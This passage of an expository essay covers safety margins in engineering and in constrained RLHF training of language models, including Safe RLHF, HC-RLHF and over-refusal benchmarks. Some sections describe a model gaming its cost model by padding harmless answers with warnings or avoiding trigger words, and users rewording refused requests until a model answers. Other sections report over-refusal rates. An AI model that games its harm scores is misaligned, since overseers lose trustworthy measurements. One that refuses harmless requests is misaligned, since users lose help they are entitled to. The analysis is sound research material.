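This removed 2 degrees of slack that nobody had planned, and BCOOLER still complied with the limit as the engineers had written it. The water's actual temperature depends on which sensor was wrong. If the main sensor was reading 2 degrees too low, the water was at 47 rather than 45, and the unplanned slack would have been the only protection against the faulty sensor, as in the reactor example.

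Luo and colleagues also worked with Trane to relax some of the constraints. Facility managers had never had to write down their constraints so precisely, and the first list was sometimes too strict. Some constraints conflicted, at times leaving BCOOLER with no permitted action, and others barred it from energy-saving actions that the old controller took.

These changes were probably sensible, but this way of finding errors favors loosening. People notice a limit that is too strict because it blocks savings, and they may not notice one that is too loose until something goes wrong. An organization that reviews only the limits that get in its way will gradually lose margin, even if each decision is reasonable.

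BCOOLER also had a fallback. If no combination passed the filter or a violation exceeded a tolerated amount, the old controller took over until a person switched BCOOLER back on. A reliable fallback reduces the need for margin because it limits how long a violation lasts. This fallback works for a chiller plant because the old controller can safely take over at any moment.

### Safety factors and failure probabilities

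Structural engineers have traditionally protected against error with a safety factor, the ratio of a structure's strength to the load it has to carry. With a factor of 2, a beam that has to carry 100 kilonewtons must be able to bear 200.

*Safety, Reliability and Structural Design* argues that the probability of failure should replace this ratio. Both load and strength vary, so an engineer can't judge how safe a structure is from the safety factor alone. Suppose two beams each have an average strength of 200 kN and an average load of 100 kN, with strength and load normally distributed. If the first beam's standard deviations are 20 kN for strength and 15 kN for load, it fails with a probability of about 1 in 30,000. If the second beam's are twice as large, its probability of failure is about 1 in 44. Both beams have a safety factor of 2, but the second is about 700 times as likely to fail.

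In probabilistic design, the engineer chooses an acceptable probability of failure and calculates the strength needed to achieve it. If good quality control keeps the standard deviations of strength and load to only 5 kN each, an average strength of 126 kN is enough for a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. This uses much less material than a safety factor of 2, and anyone can check the reasoning.

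Suppose the contractor leaves out a third of the bolts and the beam loses a third of its strength. The beam with a safety factor of 2 can still bear about 133 kN and carries its load, but the other can bear only 84 kN and fails. The calculation was correct for the variation it covered, but it did not include the contractor's mistake.

Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that probabilistic design and safety factors complement each other. They consider probabilistic analysis particularly useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of safety measures, but in most applications too much is uncertain for it to give an objective probability of failure. They regard safety factors as indispensable for dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, raises the ethical question of how far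 designers are responsible for future uses and misuses of what they design.

A supporter of probabilistic design could reply that the engineer should include the contractor's mistake in the calculation. To meet the same target, the beam needs a strength of about 128 kN if the probability of the mistake is 1 in 20,000, and about 160 kN if it is 1 in 1,000. The engineer may have no data to choose between these probabilities, and the required strength then depends mostly on a guess. But other engineers can see the guess and dispute it, whereas they can't tell from a factor of 2 which mistakes it should cover.

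Engineers combine the two approaches. Vrouwenvelder (2014) writes in *Reliability based structural design* that a Bayesian reliability analysis should in principle be able to handle every uncertainty. In daily practice, however, engineers use simplified, semi-probabilistic calculations and still rely on other concepts such as robustness, the ability of a structure to survive local damage without collapsing.

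Engineers choose the size of a fixed factor by convention and experience. Experience is a good guide for ordinary beams, because engineers have built many of them and investigated the failures. It is a much weaker guide for a new kind of structure. A fixed factor also protects only against errors that amount to more load or less strength. Making a beam twice as strong as necessary does not help if a flood washes away the ground under its supports, just as a tighter limit on traffic risk did not keep the courier out of the park.

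An engineer can use both methods by deriving one margin from the measured variation and adding a second, set by judgment, for mistakes whose probability is unknown. Keeping the second margin separate prevents the engineer from shrinking it just because the measured variation has fallen.

### Drift toward the boundary

In a chemical plant, an engineer moves the set point on purpose. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued that organizations also move toward their limits without anyone deciding that they should. He pictured the possible ways of working as a space with three boundaries. The organization goes bankrupt beyond the first, the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second, and people lose control of the work and may cause an accident beyond the third.

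Management pushes for lower costs, which moves work away from the boundary of economic failure. Staff look for easier ways to do their jobs, which moves it away from the boundary of excessive workload. People also constantly try small variations and tend to keep those that save money or effort. Work is therefore likely to move gradually toward the boundary of unsafe operation. Safety campaigns push in the opposite direction, but only while they last.

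Backup protections can hide this movement. If a plant has several independent defenses against an accident, someone can skip one without any visible effect because the others still work. The saving is immediate, but people in other departments may then skip the remaining defenses, so the safety of one person's shortcut depends on what they do.

Rasmussen cites the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Decisions about the ship's equipment, cargo, passenger numbers, timetable and docking procedure all contributed. The people who made these decisions worked in different places, each trying to be efficient, and none could easily see the combined effect.

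Unlike the optimizer in the boundary theorem, Rasmussen's workers often do not know where the boundary is, so they may find it only by crossing it.

The model leads to a serious objection to margins. Rasmussen writes that if designers increase the distance between normal work and loss of control, people will very likely adapt and use it up. Safety then depends on how easily they can recover from a mistake. Suppose the courier gets better brakes and rides faster, so that the stopping distance stays the same. The added margin is gone and any crash happens at a higher speed, so the better brakes can make riding less safe.

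### Evidence for the drift

Rasmussen supports the claim with road-safety research, which found that people compensated for anti-lock brakes and separate bicycle paths. These findings show that adaptation can offset the benefit of a safety measure, but not that it always offsets all of it. A driver's situation also differs from an organization's. A driver can feel the better brakes immediately and personally gains from going faster, whereas in a company one department may own a margin that another would profit from using.

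For organizations, Rasmussen cites court reports on major accidents, including those at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. He concludes that pressure to cut costs had systematically moved the organizations toward an accident, and that the accidents were not caused by independent errors that happened to coincide. This evidence has a selection problem, because all these organizations had an accident. Investigators who work backward from a disaster will usually find cost pressure and broken rules, but they might find the same in a company that has never had one. Rasmussen notes that people almost never follow work rules to the letter, even in nuclear power plants.

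*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in a simulation based on Rasmussen's own description, so it shows that the drift follows from his assumptions, but not how common it is in real organizations. A better test would measure the margins of many organizations over several years and compare those under strong pressure with those under weak pressure.

However, organizations can evidently keep a margin, at least for a while, if they keep working at it. In research that Rasmussen reviews, a group at Berkeley observed the crews of aircraft carriers, who do dangerous work under great time pressure, and attributed their high reliability to constant learning and overlapping duties. Rasmussen also credits ordinary safety work, including campaigns, with the high level of industrial safety at the time.

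The drift is most plausible when accidents are rare, because people then get little warning. If a shortcut causes an accident once in 1,000 trips, a courier has a 61% chance of taking it 500 times without one. That record would be weak evidence that the shortcut is safe, but it could easily persuade the courier and the employer.

In squeeze and shift, people also move closer to a limit after a period without trouble, but the engineer first measures the variation and calculates how much room it requires. The temperature comes close to its limit every day, so the engineer has plenty of data. A worker who takes a shortcut because nothing has gone wrong so far has no comparable measurement.

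The evidence justifies planning for people to use up some of a margin, but not all of it. If they use up 60% of a 5-point margin, 2 points are left. Making the margin larger to compensate may help, but it also gives people more reason to think the official limit is exaggerated.

### Fixed limits and negotiable ones

Whether adaptation uses up a margin depends on who can find out the real limit and act on it. Suppose the employer's real limit is 25 but the employer sets an official limit of 20. An agent trained with a limit of 20 settles at 20 if training succeeds. Nothing in its training depends on 25, so it has no reason to move toward it.

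A human courier may average 22 one month and hear no complaint. After a few such months, the courier learns that 20 is not the real limit, and may eventually work out that the employer objects only above 25. The courier can also argue for a higher limit, for example by pointing out that a competitor allows 25. Rasmussen's objection therefore applies much more directly to people than to an agent with a fixed training limit.

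The agent's margin can also be lost. If the agent keeps learning after deployment, and the employer drops the official limit from training and only suspends the agent whenever its average exceeds 25, the agent can learn the real limit just as a person would. BCOOLER's daily retraining did not create this problem, because its limits were in a separate configuration file and the filter applied them regardless of what the networks had learned about energy use. The filter could still pass an action that broke a limit if a sensor was faulty or a prediction was wrong.

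The people around an agent can also loosen its limits. Luo and colleagues relaxed constraints that kept BCOOLER from saving energy, and the designers of any trained system will see how much reward its margin gives up. Under pressure to cut costs, they may reduce the margin a little after every month without an incident. The agent would still operate exactly at its training limit, but the organization would be gradually moving that limit closer to the real one.

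Rasmussen's main advice is to make the boundary visible and give people a chance to practice near it. He argues that working close to a known boundary may be safer and more efficient than requiring a large margin that people erode in unpredictable ways. This suits tasks in which people can notice they are getting close and recover in time, such as braking on a wet road. It works less well for rare and irreversible accidents, because practice is impossible and a visible boundary also shows everyone how much room they have left to use.

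Skogestad describes a controller that uses a margin only under strict conditions. It runs a fan to ventilate a cow barn and normally keeps carbon dioxide at or below 1,000 parts per million. A heater helps on cold days, but on extremely cold days it may already be at full power. If the temperature then drops to 0°C, the controller slows the fan to keep the cows from freezing and lets carbon dioxide rise above 1,000. At 3,000, where the cows would get sick, the controller prioritizes air quality again, even if the barn gets colder.

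The carbon dioxide range between 1,000 and 3,000 is a reserve that the controller uses only in the situation the designer intended it for. When the weather improves, the limit automatically returns to 1,000. The employer could write a similar rule that holds the courier to 20 in general, permits up to 25 for urgent medicine, and requires a record of each exception. The courier would then know the real limit, and the employer could see from the record whether exceptions were becoming routine.

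## Training language models under a limit on harm

No instrument measures how harmful a chatbot's answer is, so designers who want to limit harm in a language model train a second model, the cost model, to score the harmfulness of its answers. The limit and any margin below it are then numbers on the cost model's scale.

### Safe RLHF

Designers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the last stage of training a language model. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer. Training then raises the score that the reward model gives the language model's answers, usually with a KL penalty. If a single score covers both helpfulness and harmlessness, the two can conflict. For example, when a user asks how to commit a crime, the most helpful answer may be the most harmful one.

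Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two aims. Crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking 14 categories of harm, and then ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other more often on these separate rankings (69% and 67%) than on a single overall ranking (62%). The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model R, and the harm rankings and safety labels trained a cost model C. Training the language model then becomes a constrained problem:

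maximize E[R(x, y)], subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ d,

where x is a prompt and y is the model's answer. A Lagrange multiplier sets the weight on cost, and training updates it from a moving average of recent costs:

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ × (average cost − d).

Updating the logarithm keeps the multiplier positive. Like the ordinary update, it reacts to past costs and can therefore overshoot.

Dai and colleagues applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model. In each round they collected new answers and labels and retrained both scoring models. From the second round on, they also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The share of answers that people judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people rated the final model more helpful than the original. By the third round the model was already safe enough that training mostly raised helpfulness and held harm steady, as one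 would expect from an optimizer under a limit.

The researchers also tried seven fixed weights on the harm penalty, from 0.01 to 100. Extreme weights improved one aim but worsened the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the learned multiplier.

### What a learned limit means

Dai and colleagues use safety labels to set the zero point of the cost scale. They treat σ(C) = 1/(1 + e^(−C)) as the probability that an answer with cost C is unsafe, so a cost of 0 means 50%, a cost of 3 means 95% and a cost of −3 means 5%. They set the cost limit by hand, at 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two, which put it 3 points below the boundary between safe and unsafe as a margin.

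A limit of −3 applies to the average score, so it does not mean that 5% of answers are harmful. The researchers first wrote the constraint to require every answer to score at most 0, but they replaced it with a limit on the average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that every possible answer is safe. Under an average, harmless answers can offset harmful ones. If nine answers in ten score −5 and the tenth scores 15, the average is −3, even though the tenth is almost certainly harmful.

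The offset can also grow. Suppose the model learns to add warnings to its harmless answers, which lowers their cost from −5 to −7 without making anyone safer. It can now give the harmful answer 18% of the time and still keep its average cost at −3. The courier could not do this, because every trip had a cost of at least 10.

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) avoids this by using costs that are 1 if an unwanted behavior occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The average cost is the fraction of answers with the behavior, so a limit of 0.02 allows it in at most 2% of answers. No answer can have a cost below 0, so only more answers without a violation can offset one. The drawback is that a mild violation counts as much as a severe one.

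The scores can be wrong. In tests, Dai and colleagues' cost models put 96% of answers on the correct side of zero in the first round and about 85% in later rounds. A 3-point margin helps when the model scores a harmful answer slightly too low, but does little when it scores one at −10.

### A margin and a test

Safe RLHF does not check whether the finished model meets the limit on new prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) added this check in a method called HC-RLHF. The method follows the Seldonian framework for designing learning algorithms, which Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019. The user states a limit and a tolerated probability of error, and the algorithm may return nothing.

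HC-RLHF has three steps.

1. Split the prompts into a large training set and a smaller test set.
2. Train a candidate model for helpfulness, subject to average cost + K × standard deviation ≤ d.
3. Have the candidate answer the test prompts and calculate an upper bound on its expected cost. Return the candidate if the bound is within the limit, and otherwise report "no solution found".

The bound in the last step comes from Student's t-test. For m test answers with standard deviation s, it is

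average cost + t × s/√m,

where t depends on the tolerated probability of error and is about 1.28 for 10%. Suppose the limit is 0, the standard deviation is 8 and there are 4,000 test answers. The bound is then the average cost plus 0.16. A candidate that averages −0.5 passes, because its bound is −0.34. One that averages −0.1 fails with a bound of 0.06, although its measured average is within the limit. With only 400 test answers, the allowance would be 0.51.

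The margin in training is much larger than the test requires. Chittepu and colleagues calculate K by adding two terms of the form t/√n, after multiplying the one for the number of answers in a training batch by 4 and the one for the size of the test set by 2. With 128 answers per batch and 4,000 test answers, K is about 0.5, so a standard deviation of 8 gives a margin of 4.0 points. This is about 25 times the allowance in the test, and the batch term accounts for more than nine-tenths of the margin.

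The optimizer's curse justifies inflating the margin somewhat, because training compares thousands of slightly different models on the same prompts. Chittepu and colleagues chose the factors 4 and 2 because these values balanced safety and helpfulness well in practice. A designer could instead measure how much the average measured harm rises from training prompts to new ones over several runs, and set the margin to that increase plus the test's allowance.

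The guarantee does not depend on the training margin. Even if the margin is too small, an unsafe candidate has at most a 10% chance of passing, as long as the test prompts were not used in training. A small margin only makes "no solution found" more likely. But the guarantee no longer holds if the designer keeps trying candidates until one passes. If ten unsafe candidates each have a 10% chance of passing on fresh test prompts, the chance that at least one passes is 65%.

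### Results of HC-RLHF

The researchers trained Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. They checked the guarantee on the smallest model, with a limit of 0, a tolerated error of 10% and 1,000 training prompts resampled for each trial. All 30 candidates passed the test and also met the limit on a large separate set of prompts.

If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in a row would occur only about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. It is weaker evidence about the test, which never had to reject a candidate. The limit may also have been easy to meet. Chittepu and colleagues trained this cost model on comparisons alone, without the safe and unsafe labels. Adding 5 to every score would not change any comparison, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. With a similar cost model, the group later found that a starting model without any safety training already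 had an average score of about 0, while 45% of its answers scored as unsafe.

A second experiment used stricter limits on Llama3.2-3B, with 72,000 training prompts, 4,000 test prompts and one run per limit. HC-RLHF met all five limits (0, −4, −7, −9 and −12). Safe RLHF met the first three but missed −9 and −12. Safe RLHF trains the model to the limit itself, so small errors can put it on either side. It might have met −12 if the researchers had trained the model with a limit of −16.

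GPT-4o-mini also compared the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts.

| Model | Judged on | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | Helpfulness | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Harmlessness | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Helpfulness | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmlessness | 49% | 18% | 33% |

The lead in harmlessness is about as large as chance could produce with 100 prompts, while the lead in helpfulness is clearer. The helpfulness lead is surprising because a tighter limit cannot raise the best score the optimizer can reach. Perhaps Safe RLHF's training stopped further from its optimum, or the judge gave safer answers credit for helpfulness. The results still show that a margin need not make a model noticeably less helpful.

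### What the guarantee covers

HC-RLHF's guarantee applies to the cost model's average score on prompts like those in the test. If the cost model gives low scores to a whole class of harmful answers, the guarantee still holds even though those answers are harmful. More test prompts would not fix this, because the t-test accounts only for variation in the scores and assumes that they measure harm correctly.

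Chittepu and colleagues note that the guarantee may also fail when users' prompts change, for instance because people rephrase harmful requests to evade detection. The test can also miss rare catastrophic answers. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers such an answer, a test with 4,000 prompts misses it two times in three. The t-test also assumes that the average score is roughly normally distributed, which is unrealistic when a few extreme scores dominate the average.

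### A fixed penalty and new labels

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) criticize the cost model, which scores how harmful an answer is. Five safe answers to a prompt yield only five safety labels but ten pairwise comparisons. Each comparison pushes up the score of the less safe answer, and together they can push a harmless answer above zero, where it counts as harmful. A designer who trusts these scores would train the language model to avoid good answers.

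They also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacted to particular words. A novelist asked how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the answer was that this is impossible without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith. The cost model scored this answer 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1, which counts as unsafe. It also scored a refusal 0.70, apparently because the refusal contained the words "dangerous and unethical". The model can also score harmful answers as safe if they avoid such words.

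Pandit and colleagues instead trained a classifier directly on answers labeled safe or unsafe, and it scored the two examples 0.05 and 0.35. It agreed with human safety judgments about 92% of the time. Its scores run from 0 to 1, so harmless answers cannot offset much harm in the average. If the average is at most 0.05, at most 10% of answers can score 0.5 or higher. The labels also contain a safety margin, because annotators marked as unsafe any content that could help a malicious user, whatever the actual user's intent. This rule is simple to apply, but it may teach a model to refuse legitimate requests.

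The method also replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty:

maximize E[R] − λ × max(E[C] − d, 0).

The penalty is zero within the limit, so the model gains nothing from going further below it. A model that exceeds the limit by more than ε incurs a penalty of more than λε. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max and λ is at least R_max/ε, that penalty is larger than any possible gain in reward. The policy that maximizes reward minus penalty therefore exceeds the limit by at most ε, and its reward is at least as high as that of the best policy within the limit.

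In the courier's case, any fixed penalty above the shadow price of 0.133 makes the half-and-half policy the best one, with a cost of exactly 25. To keep the excess below 1 point, the theorem's formula gives a penalty of 10, which is 75 times the shadow price. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate fixed penalty without calculating R_max.

A fixed penalty avoids a multiplier that swings during training, but it leaves no slack. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best policy, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network, so the proof does not fully support the word "certifiable". HC-RLHF's separate test gives better evidence about the model that training actually produces.

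Human evaluators preferred the new method to the baselines in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness, including on jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests. The new method changes both the cost model and the penalty, so these results don't separate their effects. The examples of misjudged answers suggest that the new labels matter at least as much as the new penalty formula.

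### A penalty that starts before the limit

A penalty can also begin some distance inside the limit and grow gradually. *DAPO* (2025), a method for training language models to solve math problems, uses one for the length of answers. The system cuts off any answer at 20,480 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. The length penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows in a straight line:

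penalty = (length − 16,384)/4,096,

up to a maximum of 1 at the cutoff. An answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway through this zone, loses 0.5.

A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model in this zone should write another 410 tokens only if they raise its chance of being correct by more than 5 percentage points. It can still use the extra tokens on a hard problem. If the designer moved the cutoff to 16,384 tokens instead, a sound solution that ran slightly over would count as a failure.

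A margin below the token limit helps because a model cannot predict how long its reasoning will be, and being cut off just before the final answer wastes all the earlier work. The margin has little to do with measurement error, since a computer can count tokens exactly. A graded penalty on harm would be harder to justify, because its starting point and slope would be set on the cost model's scale, and the designer would have to know how much helpfulness each point on that scale is worth.

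### Limits on the worst answers

A limit on the average harm score ignores how the scores are distributed. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called RAD, which compares the whole distribution with that of a reference model, usually the model before safety training. The trained model's scores are stochastically smaller if its least harmful answer scores no higher than the reference's least harmful answer, and the same holds at every other rank up to the most harmful. This condition is strong because it means the trained model exceeds any given harm score no more often than the reference does.

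RAD trains against a weaker condition that is easier to optimize. It takes the reduction in cost at each rank, counts increases as zero, and requires the average to be at least κ. Suppose the model reduces the cost by 12 at nine ranks out of ten but increases it by 50 at the highest. The average reduction counted this way is 10.8, which satisfies κ = 10, but the actual average cost has fallen by only 5.8 and the worst tenth of answers is much more harmful than before.

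The paper's guarantee therefore applies in full only if the cost does not rise at any rank that is given weight. Chittepu and colleagues report that such increases typically shrink toward zero as training converges. A designer can also give more weight to the highest ranks, for example by weighting only the worst fraction, which controls the CVaR.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each weighting. The starting model's average cost was about 0, so they used κ = 10 for RAD and a limit of −10 for Safe RLHF. They used the cost model from training to measure the share of safe answers, and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the methods on HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts not used in training.

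| Method | Safe answers | Better than Safe RLHF on HarmBench | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55% | – | – |
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% | 40% |
| RAD, one high rank | 88% | 40% | 32% |
| RAD, worst fraction (CVaR) | 97% | 29% | 25% |
| RAD, weights rising exponentially | 96% | 28% | 20% |

RAD with equal weights did no better than Safe RLHF, so most of the benefit seems to come from emphasizing the worst answers. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost in the tail, which a designer would want if severe answers do most of the harm. Its answers also earned less reward than Safe RLHF's in most comparisons, while the exponential version's answers were about as helpful.

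Almost half of the reference model's answers were unsafe, so it is a weak standard by itself. The protection comes mainly from the required reduction κ, which the designer still has to choose.

### Adjusting a finished model

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so a designer may prefer to change the limit after training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, LARA, that leaves the language model unchanged and learns only λ. LARA draws several answers to each prompt and returns the one with the highest R − λC.

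With a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal policy for a given λ weights each answer's original probability by e^((R − λC)/β). Its average cost falls steadily as λ rises. LARA samples answers to a small set of prompts, uses them to estimate the average cost at different values of λ, and runs a binary search for the λ at which that cost equals the limit.

Suppose a model gives a blunt answer half the time and a careful answer the other half. The blunt answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 6, and the careful answer has a reward of 1 and a cost of −4. The cost limit is −2, and β is 1.

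| λ | Blunt answers | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 3.3 | 1.73 |
| 0.24 | 20% | −2.0 | 1.20 |
| 0.50 | 2% | −3.8 | 1.02 |

LARA would choose a λ of 0.24, which leaves no slack. If real users ask questions that make the original model blunt 75% of the time, the same λ gives 43% blunt answers and an average cost of 0.3. To handle such a mismatch, Chittepu and colleagues suggest resampling the calibration prompts many times, finding the best λ for each sample and using one of the higher values, which adds a margin to the multiplier. They do not analyze how well this works, and resampling the same prompts cannot represent kinds of questions that are missing from them.

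On Llama-3.2-3B, the method set λ to 0.6. Lower values broke the limit on the test prompts, and higher ones met it but reduced helpfulness. LARA had the best balance of any method that left the model unchanged, but Safe RLHF did better overall.

GPT-4o-mini, however, gave similar ratings to answers chosen with λ = 0, 0.6 and 2. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scores, so Chittepu and colleagues argue that it was mostly rating general quality. Alternatively, much of the improvement may have existed only in the learned scores. Human ratings of the same answers could settle the question.

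### When a better score stops helping

Researchers have studied this problem mainly in reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained a second reward model, the proxy, on its labels. As optimization raised the proxy's score, the gold score rose at first and then fell. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines over-optimization by this pattern.

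Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used constraints to stop training at the point where text quality began to fall. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of a real one, and another measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking or informing. They used the average of several other automatic measures of text quality in place of human judgment. They then trained models on each score separately and noted the point at which this average began to fall, which they called a proxy point.

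Their best method keeps the model as close as possible to the original while holding both scores at their proxy points. It beat ordinary training with fixed weights and stayed more stable when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10% above or below the proxy points gave worse results. Because the two scores affected each other, targets estimated jointly worked better than targets estimated separately.

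This approach stops short of the highest reward because measurements show where further gains in reward start to hurt the real goal. But the designer needs some access to the real goal to find that point, which can move from run to run. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeats the search several times, with a language model as the reward model, and uses the most conservative point it finds.

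New data can delay overoptimization. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization decreases when designers repeatedly collect new preferences and retrain the reward model, but that the gains level off after about three rounds and some overoptimization remains. Changing the training method doesn't remove it either. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports the same pattern in ordinary RLHF, in methods that learn directly from preferences without a reward model, and in systems that only select among finished answers. It can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

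A cost model is open to the same problem, because training rewards any change that lowers its score. If the score depends too much on certain words, a language model can lower its cost by avoiding those words and keeping the harmful content. A tighter limit then removes some harmful answers, but it also increases the pressure to find answers that the cost model misjudges. The courier's employer measured traffic risk directly, so a lower limit always meant less risk. With a learned cost, lowering the limit from −3 to −12 could at some point make the answers worse.

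The flat GPT ratings in the LARA experiment are consistent with this, but they are weak evidence because of the judge's limitations. Safe RLHF's result is more reassuring because people, and not just the cost model, judged only 2.45% of the final answers harmful after three rounds with new prompts and labels.

To check whether a larger margin still reduces harm, a designer can train models at several limits and have people rate a sample of each model's answers. If the cost model's scores keep improving as the limit tightens but people find as much harm as before, a larger margin no longer helps and the cost model needs new data.

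Human raters can also replace the cost model in HC-RLHF's final test. Suppose they label the candidate model's answers to 1,000 new prompts and find 10 harmful ones. The designer can then be 90% confident that at most about 1.5% of answers to such prompts are harmful by the raters' standard. If the designer tolerates a rate of 2%, the candidate passes. With 20 harmful answers, the bound would be 2.7%, and the designer would have to improve the model and test it on different prompts.

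## Refusals and rule-keeping in finished language models

A limit on average harm shapes a language model during training, but a finished chatbot doesn't track the total harm it has done. It decides about each request separately, usually without information about who is asking or why. A model that works as an agent, using tools to complete a task, faces a different problem when a written rule prevents it from reaching its goal.

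### The refusal threshold

Suppose that answering a request has a probability p of leading to harm. Let a be the loss from refusing a harmless request and b the loss from answering a harmful one. Refusing then has an expected loss of (1 − p)a, and answering has an expected loss of pb. The model should refuse when pb > (1 − p)a, which is the same as

p > a/(a + b).

If a harmful answer is 49 times as bad as a needless refusal, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%.

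| Loss from a harmful answer, in needless refusals (b/a) | Refuse if the probability of harm is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 49 | 2% |
| 999 | 0.1% |

With a low threshold for refusing, most refusals can be needless even if the model estimates every probability correctly. Suppose 1,000 requests each have a 3% chance of leading to harm. Refusing them all turns away 970 harmless requests, for a loss of 970a. Answering them all leads to harm 30 times, for a loss of 30 × 49a, or 1,470a. Refusing them all is therefore the better policy.

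A limit on expected harm leads to the same kind of rule. Suppose a designer allows an average of 2.8 harmful answers per 1,000 requests and wants the model to answer as many harmless requests as possible.

| Number of requests | Chance of harm for each | Expected harmful answers if the model answers them all |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0.1% | 0.8 |
| 150 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 50 | 10% | 5.0 |

The model can answer the first two groups, which uses 2.3 of the limit, and five requests from the last group, which uses the remaining 0.5. The limit is active, and the model has to pick the five requests at random, much as the courier mixes routes. If the designer allowed one more harmful answer, the model could answer ten more requests from the last group, nine of them harmless, so the shadow price of the limit is nine needless refusals. When the ratio of b to a is 9, the threshold is 10%, which is the last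 group's chance of harm. The designer has therefore set this ratio by setting the limit, perhaps without noticing.

The courier's employer needed a margin because an error in the estimate could push the average over the limit. But when the threshold comes from known losses, uncertainty about a request is not enough reason for a margin, because the expected losses depend only on the average value of p. If p is equally likely to be 0 or 3%, the average is 1.5%, and the model should answer. Refusing at a lower estimate of p makes sense if the model's estimates are too low on average, or if the designer has to keep the number of harmful answers under a fixed limit.

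A model's estimates of harm can easily become too low. Training for helpfulness rewards answers, so it favors low estimates. Users can also create an optimizer's curse by rewording a refused request until the model answers. The wording that succeeds tends to be one for which the model's estimate of harm was unusually low.

### Chosen caution and plain error

Some needless refusals come from misjudging the request, not from a low threshold. Suppose a programmer asks how to kill a process on a computer, and the true chance of harm is one in 100,000. Refusing would be right only if a harmful answer were at least 99,999 times as bad as a needless refusal. A model that refuses has more likely reacted to the word "kill" and overestimated the chance of harm. Raising the threshold enough to let this request through would also let through any dangerous request with a lower score. The designer needs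 a model that can distinguish harmless requests from dangerous ones.

A designer can distinguish deliberate caution from error by measuring both harmful answers and needless refusals. Moving the threshold for refusal reduces one and increases the other. If needless refusals fall and harmful answers do not rise, the refusals that disappeared were errors that prevented no harm, at least on the prompts tested.

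Two benchmarks from 2024 made over-refusal easier to measure. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) describes XSTest as testing models on safe prompts that contain words or topics associated with harm, and OR-Bench as extending this with automatically generated prompts that seem toxic but are harmless. In a recent test, Llama-2-13B-Chat, an open model from 2023, failed to answer 25% of the XSTest prompts and 80% of the hard OR-Bench prompts. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from 2025, refused only 2% of the safe prompts in XSTest.

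Newer models still differ widely in how often they refuse harmless requests. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* audited 21 models and found that the highest over-refusal rate was more than 150 times the lowest. Designers may have chosen different thresholds, or some models may be much worse at recognizing harmless requests. Over-refusal rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Why correct examples can still teach refusal

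A model can learn to refuse harmless requests even when every harmless example in its training data comes with a helpful answer. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, trace this to how training examples interact. Refusals tend to repeat the same phrases, so the examples that teach refusal move the model's parameters in similar directions and their effects add up.

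Take a harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one, and let m be the logarithm of the probability of a refusal minus that of the helpful answer. A small training step of size η on harmful prompts changes m by approximately

η × (⟨g_refuse, g_harm⟩ − ⟨g_help, g_harm⟩).

Here g_harm is the average gradient from the harmful prompts, while g_refuse and g_help are the gradients that the harmless prompt would produce if its correct response were a refusal or a helpful answer, respectively. Chen and colleagues found that g_harm is more similar to g_refuse than to g_help, so teaching the model to refuse harmful prompts also makes it more likely to refuse the harmless one. If each step raised m by 0.004, 500 steps would raise it by 2 and multiply the odds of a refusal over the helpful answer by about seven.

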